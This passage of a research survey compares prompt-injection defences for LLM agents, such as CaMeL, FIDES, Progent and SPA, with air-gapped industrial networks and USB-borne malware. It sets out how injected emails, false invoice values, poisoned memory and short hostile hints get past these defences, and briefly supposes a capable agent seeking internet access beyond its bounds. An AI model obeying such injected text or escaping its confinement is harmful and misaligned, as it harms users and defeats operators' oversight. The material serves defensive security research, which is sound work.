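| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
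| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Some of the remaining loss came from GPT-4o's trouble handling variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

The perfect security score is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every field those attacks used. An organisation that installs such a system won't know which fields its attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues think that everything else in these systems depends on how labels are assigned, and that designers have specified this part least. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted.

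### What a proof can guarantee

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not depend on a list of attacks, so they designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They proved that every program in it has a property called noninterference, and wrote the proofs in Lean, which checks each step by computer. The proofs also cover the interpreter that runs the agents and calls the model.

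Noninterference requires that when two runs of the same agent differ only in their untrusted inputs, such as an honest email in one and a hostile email in the other, every output labeled trusted is the same in both. Likewise, changing only the secret inputs must not change the public outputs.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the theorem compares probabilities instead of single outputs. It also allows for runs that never finish, because untrusted or secret data may influence whether the agent gets stuck. Each visible result may therefore be somewhat more likely in one version than in the other. If the two versions fail to finish with probabilities *d*₁ and *d*₂, these differences add up to at most *d*₁ + *d*₂ over all visible results. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, the total is at most 6 percentage points. If both versions always finish, each visible result is equally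 likely in both.

The guarantee holds only if the developer labels the data sources correctly and puts a check on every sensitive tool. The proofs treat each reply from the model as a random draw that depends only on the conversation so far. They also cover only tools and data that are part of the program, while a real agent deals with outside services. Noninterference keeps an untrusted statement from influencing anything that carries a trusted label, but it doesn't make the statement true.

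Strict noninterference would rule out many ordinary requests, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. LLMbda therefore has a command, "endorse", that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. The guarantee against untrusted influence no longer covers an endorsed value, but Garby and colleagues proved that the guarantee for secrets holds no matter how much a program endorses. Their agent lets the planner write endorsements into its program before the planner reads any outside data.

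They tested this agent on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine attacks, using three models and three repetitions. Two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, but an attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Removing the power to endorse blocked this attack, but it also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack, from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 65% to 54% on another.

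Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that the split defeats from those that need a policy check. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the plan for the user's task would never include. For example, an attempt to steal money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent payments. In the other 47, the correct plan includes the tools the attack needs.

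In reruns of CaMeL, its policy checks prevented very few attacks and reduced the number of tasks it completed by nearly half. Without the checks, CaMeL completed about 67% of the unattacked tasks on one model and 71% on another, and five attacks succeeded in the 622 attacked runs that finished. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded in 588 runs, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the tasks on either model. The benchmark probably understates the checks' value because its attacks were fixed, while an attacker who knew the design would concentrate on the cases that only the checks can stop.

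*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs about particular plans. One plan with CaMeL-style labels is secure even if an attacker completely controls the reader. But labels that track only the data do not secure every plan, because a plan can also branch on the reader's answer, and the branch it takes can leak information. CaMeL has a strict mode designed for this case, but the proofs do not model it.

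### An adaptive attack on Progent

According to Narisetty and colleagues, nobody has yet tested CaMeL or FIDES against the kind of attack that broke the twelve defences in Nasr's study. They ran a small test of this kind on Progent, a related defence. Progent checks each tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments, but it does not split the agent in two. Ordinary code does the checking, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and can loosen them after seeing what the tools return.

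That rule-writing model is the weak point, because it reads untrusted content. To try to get the model to add a malicious action to the rules, Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack that presented the action as a routine step somebody had already authorised. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the rule-writer. They tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, with every planted attack for each task, and ran everything three times.

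Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time against the undefended agent and 4.2% of the time when Progent protected it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one, at 2.6%. But with Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, chosen to seem harmless to the rule-writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. They wrote one template by hand, while Nasr and colleagues ran automated searches and recruited hundreds of people. In the office environment no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison rests on 16 tasks. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this type, but they acknowledge these limits and say the result does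 not establish that such defences are harder to beat.

### Newer independent tests

Most AgentDojo attacks try to give the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts the task the agent is already doing. In one, the user tells the agent to refund a customer for a damaged item, using the amount in the shop's order record, $899.99. The customer's evidence gives $1,074.99 as the correct amount. The agent is supposed to issue a refund anyway, so the attack needs no unexpected tool.

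Across five models, these attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time against undefended agents and 15.4% of the time against agents with Progent. Progent's rules cover arguments as well as tools, but the agent often has to look up the right value while it works, so a rule written from the user's request cannot specify it. CaMeL, with policies that accept amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, cut the success rate to 1.3%. This is good evidence that checking where a value came from stops attacks that get past a gate without provenance labels.

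But CaMeL completed only 13.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 95.3% for the undefended agents. The 1.3% may therefore be low partly because CaMeL often failed at a task before an attack could succeed.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Devil is in the Context*. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than those in the original studies, on 40 office tasks from AgentDojo. The benchmark's own attacks never succeeded, even without a defence. They then rewrote the attacks to fit the user's topic and to take effect only under a stated condition. Seven of the 40 succeeded against the undefended agent and one against CaMeL, which completed 11 of the 40 tasks. They also note that tracking sources within a session does not cover instructions the agent saves to long-term memory.

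The reported share of tasks that CaMeL completes therefore ranges from 77% in its developers' test to 13.3% in Zhang's. The models, tasks and policies all differ, so the figures do not measure the same thing. Zhang's tasks were probably the hardest for CaMeL because they depend heavily on values the agent has to look up.

Some detectors achieved a much better trade-off between security and usefulness in these tests. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through three of Chang's 40 attacks while the agent completed 90% of the tasks. In Zhang's test, a filter of the same general type cut attack success to 6.6%, and the agent could still complete 98% of the tasks. A company that expects only crude attacks could reasonably choose either over CaMeL. Advocates of separation would answer that Nasr's twelve defences also looked good until somebody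 attacked them seriously, and neither test let an attacker keep searching for texts that would beat these filters.

The label "CaMeL-style" does not guarantee protection either. *INFUSE* (2026) tested one such control, adapted for command-line agents, on five models with 200 combinations of attack and task for each. Neither this control nor Progent measurably reduced attack success. The result applies only to these adaptations. It may be because a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so a plan that lets the agent use it also permits most of what an attacker would want.

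## The case that isolation erodes, and the case that the comparison misleads

An agent with a command line is useful because it can do almost anything, which also makes it hard to confine. Critics of air gaps see the same conflict in factories and power stations, where staff make one exception after another to keep isolated computers supplied and repaired, until little isolation remains.

### The industrial air gap as a myth

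Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security specialist, argued in a 2013 column for Communications of the ACM that air gaps erode because plants still need files from outside. He was writing about SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) systems, which operators use to monitor and control equipment such as power grids and waterworks. An engineer can create an air gap by unplugging the cable to the business network. But then a consultant sends new control logic to fix a fault that has been halting production, Adobe issues an urgent update for the software that displays the plant's manuals, and the laboratory sends a recipe that will improve the product. The engineer copies the files onto a USB drive and carries it to the plant floor, which is how the Stuxnet worm spread. A laptop can also carry malware, and the Slammer worm entered several control systems by modem.

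Byres concludes that cutting the cable creates new routes into the plant, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect.

The risk adds up even if each crossing is fairly safe. Suppose one drive in a thousand carries working malware, and staff plug in 20 drives a week, or 1,040 a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one infection in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 65%. An agent that reads a thousand emails and web pages a day could take about as many risks in a day as those staff take in a year. Advocates of enforced separation accept the number of crossings and try to make each one harmless.

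The column's best figures come from Sean McGurk, a former head of a cybersecurity centre at the US Department of Homeland Security. In hundreds of assessments of private companies, McGurk's teams never found an operations network separate from the business network. On average they found 11 direct connections between the two, and in extreme cases as many as 250. These companies weren't isolated, but we can't tell from the figures how many had tried to be, so they are poor evidence of how often a real air gap decays.

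Byres calls the belief that a control system is completely isolated a myth, though he allows for exceptions, such as home thermostats and perhaps the control systems of nuclear reactors. In *SCADA Air Gaps*, he also denies having attacked data diodes. He objects to the belief because engineers who hold it watch the network and ignore the drives and laptops. A site that relies on isolation alone has a single point of failure.

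### Replies from industry

One of the best replies came before the column. In Digital Bond's *Air Gaps Dead, Network Isolation Making a Comeback* (2011), an employee of Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells one-way gateways, responded to an earlier post by Byres. According to this reply, water companies, classified government sites and many safety systems still used true air gaps. Most other plants had connected to their business networks to save money, because software that used live plant data generally cut a large facility's costs by 3% to 8%. If such a plant disconnected, it could usually still run safely but would struggle to make a profit. A one-way gateway, like an outward data diode, would let it keep those savings without a two-way connection.

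The reply also rejects the idea that a plant that has to import updates anyway may as well install a firewall. It contrasts being 99% protected all the time with being 100% protected 99% of the time. Both options average 99%, so the better choice depends on the attacker. A worm spreading at random will almost always arrive while the plant is isolated, but malware hidden in an update gets in during the other 1% because staff let the update in.

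The Waterfall employee concedes that gateways do not protect against insiders, infected updates or connections added later. So the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both consider one-way hardware useful but insufficient.

Later evidence supports Byres about much of industry. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, published by several governments' cyber agencies in September 2025, says that plants were traditionally isolated but that operational demands have since connected them to business systems, suppliers and cloud services. *The air gap myth and reality*, an article from ISA, an association of automation engineers, says that assessors typically find unauthorised connections in air-gapped networks, often because staff who needed remote access found a workaround. This is closer to direct evidence of decay than McGurk's figures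 because it concerns networks that were meant to be isolated, but the article gives no rate.

Nuclear power is different because its plants still rely on air gaps or data diodes to separate their security zones, as *Decoupling Strategies for Cybersecurity Zones Within a Defensive Cybersecurity Architecture* (2025) reports. But FCW's *Do air gaps protect nuke power plant systems?* (2015) reports the think tank Chatham House's warning that air gaps do not guarantee a plant's isolation from the internet. The security company Dragos adds in *Emerging Risks in the Civil Nuclear Industry* that the industry is finding it harder to keep the air gap as its main control. Still, isolation can probably last for decades where regulators demand it and owners are willing to pay for it.

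The NCSC's 2026 principles for industrial sites treat isolation partly as an emergency measure to prepare in advance. They advise operators to build critical systems that can run without outside services, where possible, and to regularly test a plan for isolating those systems. They also advise operators to consider, before adding a connection, whether it would make the plant harder to isolate later. An operator who follows this advice can accept that connections will multiply and still be able to remove them.

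### How an agent's separation could erode

Willison called his own design "pretty bad" largely because of the risk of programming mistakes, and each new feature gives developers another chance to make one. He also doubted the usual fallback of asking the user to approve risky actions. People use an assistant to avoid tedious work, so they would soon learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

At least one later system keeps the name of Willison's design but drops its central rule, which forbids the planner from reading the reader's summary of untrusted content. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the planner does read that summary. The reader is told to ignore any orders in the content and to mark suspicious passages with a warning, so the defence depends on the exposed model resisting the attack. A test of this version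 therefore provides little evidence about Willison's design, whatever the result.

Other designers have made exceptions deliberately. FIDES lets its planner open a hidden value, and LLMbda lets a program endorse an untrusted one, because agents without such exceptions complete fewer tasks. The engineer in Byres's column picks up a USB drive for much the same reason. But the agent's exceptions go through ordinary software, which can record each one and check it against a policy, whereas a drive may cross a plant unrecorded in somebody's pocket. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises CaMeL and FIDES for building in the two-model split, calling it a rigid choice that gives no sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. Developers who find the split too rigid have a reason to work around it.

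The NCSC's December 2025 post on prompt injection, by David C, gives this pessimism some support. It describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C believes they can't fix a language model, so developers should assume that, in the worst case, an injected instruction gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can use.

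David C warns that no product or appliance will remove the remaining risk. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. Leaving the model out is the closest an organisation can come to a true air gap for an agent.

The post also cites SQL injection as an earlier case of people putting convenience ahead of security. Researchers first described the attack in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software. His prediction is about careless deployment, though, and the post recommends the same kind of limits outside the model that CaMeL and FIDES enforce. It cites CaMeL as one of the first major publications on the subject.

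### Where the comparison misleads

The comparison with air gaps could mislead engineers, much as David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection does, by making the boundary around a planner seem as solid as a physical disconnection. The differences between plants and agents make agents harder to protect in some ways and easier in others.

**The boundary is software.** The Waterfall employee's objection to firewalls, that complex software has flaws, applies equally to an agent's controller. But engineers can prove things about software that they could not prove about a power station's staff. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives such a proof for a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools from the agent. As soon as the agent first reads untrusted content, the controller must permanently withdraw every tool an injected instruction could use. An injection then reveals nothing that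 the agent could not have revealed by carrying out its plan honestly.

The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single tool call, that the model's decision to obey does not depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It also assumes that real software behaves like the mathematical model. The fence must also be in place early enough. In one example, the agent reads a hostile email, then reads a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send messages, so the attacker can use the sending tool before the agent gives it up.

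**A reader is disposable.** An infected computer stays infected until someone notices and cleans it. A controller can start a fresh reader for every email, so an attack on one need not affect the next. This gives the agent an advantage, as long as nothing harmful survives in its memory. The same framework shows that if an injected program can permanently change a stored value, the agent's own plan may later send that value to the attacker. A fresh reader is also just as vulnerable as the last one, whereas technicians who clean a computer can often repair the flaw that let the malware in.

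Malware usually needs a software flaw or a user's mistake, such as opening an attachment, but a hostile email can work on an AI model as soon as the model reads it. Ordinary computers can mark part of their memory as data and refuse to run anything stored there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares this protection with what agents need, and calls the problem for agents "analogous but harder".

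This counts against the agent, and the two kinds of attack can also combine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The agent makes the mistake that the attacker would otherwise need an employee to make. However, a model does not always obey an instruction it reads, and a quarantined reader that does obey has no tool for downloading anything.

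**An agent needs outside content.** A control system can often run for a long time without outside data, but an email assistant has to read email to be useful. Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Strict noninterference would forbid this, because a stranger could obtain her private data by sending an email. The fence theorem's "relative security" instead compares the assistant with one that runs the same plan but never obeys injected instructions. The assistant still counts as secure if an injected instruction makes it send Alice's calendar, since an honest meeting request would have revealed the same thing, but not if the instruction also makes it send her password reset code.

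That definition separates some acceptable disclosures from unacceptable ones, but it covers only leaks, not attacks that make the agent do something harmful without revealing anything. Narisetty and colleagues say that nobody has a principled account of which tasks can be secured when untrusted content has to trigger an action, and call this the deepest open problem in the area. The need for outside content is therefore a serious disadvantage for the agent. Byres would reply that plants also need a steady supply of outside content, so the difference is partly one of degree.

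**A model may test its own boundary.** Unlike a turbine, a capable agent might look for a way onto the internet if that would help it finish a task, even when no attacker has interfered. The split gives little protection against this because it treats the planner as trusted and guards only against what the planner might read. The closest equivalent in a plant is an insider, so the agent compares badly with the plant here too.

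*Cyber roundup*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, summarises an incident report by the UK's AI Security Institute on agents in a test. The agents had unrestricted internet access, so the incident does not show that they could have defeated a working barrier. The report nevertheless puts human vigilance ahead of technical barriers for more capable agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC has urged organisations to run agents in confined environments, supervise them and tightly restrict their access.

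### Four questions that divide the views

The three views differ on whether an attack can travel in data the boundary is meant to let through. For agents, Narisetty and colleagues propose testing defences such as CaMeL with the kind of adaptive attack that broke the detectors. If almost none of the attacks succeeded, that would support enforced separation, but if these defences failed too, it would support the erosion view. Researchers should also record how the successful attacks worked, because an attack that runs a program on a plant's computer needs a different remedy from one that puts a false account number into an approved payment. If most of the successful attacks inserted false values, that would suggest that the comparison with malware misleads.

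People may also carry an attack across the gap. Breaches in which the technical barrier worked but an employee brought in an infected drive support the view that isolation erodes. For agents, the equivalent evidence would be how often users paste in hostile text or approve a harmful action. Narisetty and colleagues want tests to count how often a defence requires user approval. A system that rarely requires it, and whose users usually refuse harmful requests, would support the case for enforced separation. If users approve nearly everything, the approval step gives little protection.

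The boundary may also not be where its owners think it is. McGurk's figures would be much more useful if they covered only sites that claimed to be isolated and gave the share with an unrecorded connection. Auditors could collect similar figures for agents by tracing every path that untrusted text can take to the planner and checking the provenance labels along the way. The more hidden paths they found, the stronger the case would be for erosion over enforced separation. If auditors could reliably find such paths in software but not in plants, agents would have an advantage that the comparison hides.

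It is unclear whether the separation can be maintained when an agent needs feedback. A pumping station can send its logs without receiving a reply, but a planner often needs the result of one step before it can choose the next. Researchers could give the planner increasing amounts of information and measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed at each level. If a few yes-or-no answers restored most of the agent's usefulness and attacks still failed, that would be good evidence that enforced separation can work. If the agent became useful only once its planner could read ordinary text, developers would be under constant pressure to let it do so.

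## Removable media and the data a reader passes on

Data that a boundary lets through by design can carry an attack. The best evidence from air-gapped networks is ESET's comparison of 17 malicious toolkits, all of which used USB drives to cross the gap.

### How the 17 frameworks crossed

ESET counted only malware that sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, either to carry commands in and data out or just to carry data out. This definition excludes malware that crosses a gap, does damage and never reports back, which may partly explain why every framework on the list was a spying tool. It also excludes intruders who come in over a forgotten network connection. The study therefore shows how spies have crossed real air gaps, but not how often drives are the cause when isolation fails.

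Attackers operate most of the frameworks entirely from a distance. ESET calls these "connected" frameworks, and they work roughly as follows.

1. The attacker infects a computer that is on the internet, often by email.
2. Malware on that computer waits for someone to plug in a USB drive, then adds malicious code to it.
3. Someone carries the drive to the isolated network in the course of their work, and the code runs there.
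4. The code copies the files it wants onto the drive. When the drive returns to the first computer, the malware there sends them to the attacker.

The rarer "offline" frameworks use no internet-connected computer. Someone on site, either a spy or a collaborator, appears to have prepared the drive and collected the results.

About half the frameworks only carry data out, so the attacker can't give the malware new orders. The rest can also carry commands in, but most accept only a few, such as one to run a particular program stored on the drive.

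Malicious code on a drive does nothing until something runs it, and ESET found three ways this happened. Sometimes a flaw let the code run in Windows without any action by the user, most famously the flaw the Stuxnet worm used. Sometimes an employee ran it unknowingly, for example by opening a decoy document or a doctored software installer. And sometimes a person with access to the isolated computer ran the hidden code on purpose. More than three quarters of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or autorun, a Windows feature that starts a program when someone plugs in the drive, to get into the isolated network or spread inside it.

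Researchers regularly demonstrate ways to get data across an air gap using covert physical signals instead of a drive. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such signals, and advises organisations to deal with USB drives first. Undocumented attacks may have happened, because security companies don't receive reports from isolated computers, and several of the 17 frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them. But attacks that use drives can go unseen for the same reasons, so this doesn't obviously explain why all the known cases used drives.

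### Agent.BTZ and Ruby Jumper

One of the 17, a worm called Agent.BTZ, got into American military networks in 2008. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said that a foreign intelligence agency had put the worm on a flash drive, and that somebody had inserted the drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East (quoted in Shachtman, 2010, *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*). Lynn also said that someone had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one, according to a report on the site of CHDS, an American centre for homeland security studies.

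The worm was simple. It copied itself from a drive to a computer and from there to the next drive, and the security company Symantec had rated its family a very low risk the year before. The military could have slowed it by turning off autorun. Instead, the Pentagon banned removable drives from November 2008 to February 2010, and needed nearly 14 months to clean its networks. The general who led the responsible command asked how many computers it had and still had no answer after more than a month.

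It is unclear whether Agent.BTZ stole anything. Some people who worked on the clean-up doubted that a foreign government was behind it, and Shachtman notes that the classified networks were barely connected to the internet. MITRE ATT&CK's *Agent.btz* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, records that the worm left a file about the infected computer on every USB drive connected to it, so data could have left that way. The case is still strong evidence that routine use of drives can carry malware into a classified network.

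Eighteen years later, attackers are still building tools of this kind. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes Ruby Jumper, a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attributes to a group backed by North Korea. Once the malware has infected a computer, it hides the files on any USB drive the user plugs in and replaces them with shortcuts with the same names. When the user takes the drive to another computer and clicks on what looks like their own file, the shortcut starts the malware. Another program uses the drive to carry commands into the air-gapped network and stolen data out of it.

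In ESET's terms, Ruby Jumper is a connected framework with a two-way channel, and an unsuspecting user triggers it. Park's evidence comes from analysing the tools, and Park names no isolated network that they were used to steal data from. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports a case with actual victims. In 2024 ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had stolen data from European governments' air-gapped systems on at least three occasions, also using USB drives.

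### The drive needs an interpreter

In the connected cases, the drive's owner was allowed to use it and had a good reason to carry it across. The boundary worked as its owners intended. The attack succeeded because something on the protected side treated the drive's contents as a program to run. Agent.BTZ relied on autorun, and Ruby Jumper relies on the ordinary Windows response to a click on a shortcut.

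A defender can therefore block data from crossing the gap or stop the software on the other side from acting on it. The Pentagon's ban did the first, and turning off autorun would have done the second. Help Net Security's *How to protect air-gapped networks from malicious frameworks* summarises ESET's advice, which combines both approaches by recommending that organisations disable USB ports where they can, clean drives before anyone plugs them in, and restrict which files can run.

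A split agent has no autorun, but the planner may read the data that the reader passes on, a tool may act on it, a program may open it, or a person may believe it. The agent's exposure to the kind of failure seen with USB drives depends on which of these happens next and how much of the data the attacker can choose.

| What the reader hands over | What interprets it next | What an attacker can still choose | Does the failure carry over? |
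|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The planner | Which of two answers it gets | Barely |
| One of eight categories | The planner | Which of eight answers it gets | Barely |
| Typed value, such as a number or date | The planner or a tool | Any value that fits the type | As a false value, not as an order |
| Free text | The planner | The wording, up to any length limit | Yes, though a short limit helps |
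| Opaque variable | A tool, another reader or the user | The whole content | Not to the planner; elsewhere it depends on the destination |
| File | The program that opens it | Anything the format allows, perhaps including code | Yes, in its original form |
| Memory entry | Whatever reads it in a later request | The content, which can lie dormant | Yes, unless its label and its isolation last as long as it does |

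### Counting what an attacker can choose

An attacker who controls the reader can convey at most one bit with a yes or no, and at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits with one of eight categories. A keyboard offers about 95 characters, so a 100-character text can convey up to 100 × log₂ 95, or about 657 bits. A text without a length limit can convey any amount of data.

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues add the type of an answer to its label, and rank types that can carry less information as safer. But they left this feature out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need it, so the published results don't show how well this feature works.

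The number of bits limits how elaborate an attack can be, but not how much damage it can do. If a planner orders parts whenever the answer to "Has this supplier passed a safety inspection?" is yes, an attacker has to falsify only one bit to trigger an order from a supplier that hasn't passed. A developer can at least list both outcomes in advance and decide whether either would be intolerable, which is impossible with free text.

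### Numbers and fixed choices

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested narrow answers by building three agents whose readers could pass the planner only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists.

The shopping agent's reader gives each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. That allows 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, or just under seven bits per review. The planner receives only the median scores and the number of reviews, so one hostile review among many has little effect. An attacker who wrote more than half of the reviews could still set the median.

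The calendar agent's reader converts a stranger's email into a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent's reader converts a bug report into a bug category, a difficulty level, and the files and line numbers that may contain the fault. Jacob and colleagues keep such lists short, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message, one number per letter.

They compared each agent with an ordinary one that reads everything. In the attacks, the shopping agent was told to abandon a product, the calendar agent to reveal the user's appointments, and the bug fixer to create an unwanted file.

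| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary | Tasks completed, restricted | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary | Attacks that succeeded, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction didn't hurt performance where the planner needed only a score or a time. The bug fixer had about a third fewer successes, because bug reports explain the problem in prose and much of that explanation doesn't fit any fixed type.

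The attacks were fixed texts, so a success rate of zero would normally be unconvincing. Here the choice of attacks matters less, because none of the attacker's words reach the planner.

A false value gets through if it has the right type, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading values from the attacks they try to stop. A hijacked reader could send the bug fixer to the wrong file and waste its time. If the attacker had planted text in one of the project's files, the reader could also use a number to direct the planner to that file, where it would read the attacker's words. The design prevents this only if the project's files are trustworthy.

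### Short free text

The bug fixer's losses give developers a reason to let a little prose through. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, let the reader send the planner a short hint before each step, with a limit of 100 characters for bug fixing. They reasoned that attacks on the strongest models now tend to need long texts, so a short hint should fit a useful clue but not a persuasive attack. As extra precautions, a separate detector screens each hint, and the planner gets a reminder not to treat it as an instruction.

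Hu and colleagues tested the system on 232 real software bugs with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Fixed attacks succeeded 97.0% of the time against an ordinary agent and never against this one. The agent also fixed 62.5% of the bugs, compared with 61.2% for the ordinary agent. With all communication from the reader blocked, it fixed none. On these tasks, letting the reader pass on 100 characters at a time restored all the bug-fixing ability lost under complete separation.

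They then attacked their own design. They used an automated search to generate 20 hostile hints and hid an instruction in the bug report telling the reader to pass one on word for word. In a separate test of this step, the reader complied every time, leaving only the detector and the planner's judgement as protection.

The full attack succeeded on 11 of the 232 bugs, or 4.7%. Hostile hints got past the detector in 57 cases. The planner usually checked them against the code and went on to find the real bug, but in those 11 cases it eventually carried out the attacker's order. When Hu and colleagues reran the 11 cases five times each, the attack never succeeded again. They attribute the original successes to chance, but accept that any success counts as a breach. An attacker who can file many bug reports can keep trying until one works.

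The risk may be higher than 4.7%. The limit applies to each hint, so 20 hints could carry 2,000 characters. Hu and colleagues did not develop an attack that builds its case over several steps, because it would have cost too much. In a smaller experiment, raising the limit from 50 towards 200 characters increased both the share of bugs fixed and the share of attacks that worked.

Passing short text to the planner therefore carries a weaker form of the risk that USB drives posed to air-gapped machines. The planner interprets text that the attacker partly controls, so the defence depends on the planner not following any instructions the attacker includes. This risk may be sensible for an agent that proposes changes for a programmer to review. It is harder to justify for an agent that can move money, because an automated search with a modest budget has already found hints that sometimes work.

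### Opaque variables and files

An opaque variable hides the reader's text behind a placeholder name, so the planner avoids the USB failure. But the agent can still pass the text on to someone else. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a colleague. If one email contains an instruction to write an empty summary and the reader follows it, the agent will send the empty summary.

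The right rule for a value depends on where it ends up. FIDES can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing its text to be untrusted. This would block an attacker's address substituted for Bob's, but not a misleading paragraph sent to Bob. The planner can also pass a variable to another reader, as in Willison's proposed design. The second reader also has no tools, but it is then as exposed as the first.

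*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* models split agents in which an attacker can make the reader's answer draw on anything the reader received with the question, including secrets. If the planner sends the reader a password along with a stranger's email, the password may come back inside a variable labelled as a meeting title. The planner would not detect the password when it put that title on an invitation to the stranger.

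The original problem returns when the reader produces files. Suppose the reader turns a supplier's price list into a spreadsheet, and an employee opens it. The spreadsheet program interprets whatever the attacker got the reader to put there, which could include formulas or a macro. If the reader writes a script and a tool runs it automatically, the tool does the same job as autorun. The split between planner and reader offers no protection in either case, because the employee's computer and the tool process the file even though the planner never saw it. The remedies are the ones that cross-domain solutions use, such as converting the content to a simpler format or rebuilding it.

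The bug-fixing agent of Jacob and colleagues has a stricter remedy. Its reader attempts a fix, which goes to another isolated model rather than into the finished software. That model compares several repair plans written by a clean planner and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then writes the actual fix on a fresh copy of the code. In an air-gapped plant, this would be like letting a contractor's laptop help choose between the plant's own repair procedures without ever connecting it to the plant's systems.

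### Memory as a reused drive

A USB drive is dangerous partly because people reuse it. It picks up malware from an exposed computer, and days later its owner plugs it into a protected one without suspecting anything. The contents look familiar, and in Ruby Jumper they even have the same names as the owner's files.

An agent's long-term memory, which persists between requests, can work in the same way. For example, a reader might save a note while processing a hostile web page. The controller then discards the reader, which would normally end the attack, but the note remains. A week later, a planner searches the memory for anything relevant to a new request and finds what appears to be one of the agent's own notes. The attacker doesn't need to know when this will happen or what the user will ask.

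Shared documents can spread the same risk further because several agents may read one project page and write to others. An injected instruction could then spread from page to page, much as Agent.BTZ spread between drives and computers. A yes-or-no answer normally affects only one decision unless somebody saves it.

Girrens and Wang designed SPA, published in August 2026, for agents that keep such a memory. In their example of the altered invoice, the user asks the agent on Monday to fetch the invoice from a company called Acme and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. The invoice contains the attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. The instruction may change the plan if Tuesday's planner reads it, and the false account number is a danger even if the planner doesn't read the instruction.

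SPA deals with the two dangers separately. It splits every saved result into the value, a provenance label, and a description for later planners.

1. On Monday, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan includes a description of each result it expects, such as "details of the Acme invoice", so the invoice's author has no influence over the description.
2. The controller runs the plan and saves the invoice with a label that marks it as untrusted.
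3. On Tuesday, the planner sees the description but not the invoice. It writes a new plan that retrieves the invoice by reference and passes the account number to the payment tool.
4. Before anything runs, a checker restores Monday's label and follows it through the plan. If the payment tool accepts only trusted values, the checker rejects the whole plan.

The planner cannot retry, because repeated corrections could let hostile content influence it. Like CaMeL's interpreter, the checker cannot identify legitimate values, so it blocks the payment even when the invoice is genuine.

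To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into series of two to five linked requests, with the attacks in place at the start of each series. They used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, and compared SPA with versions that lacked some of its protections.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees saved values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
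| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

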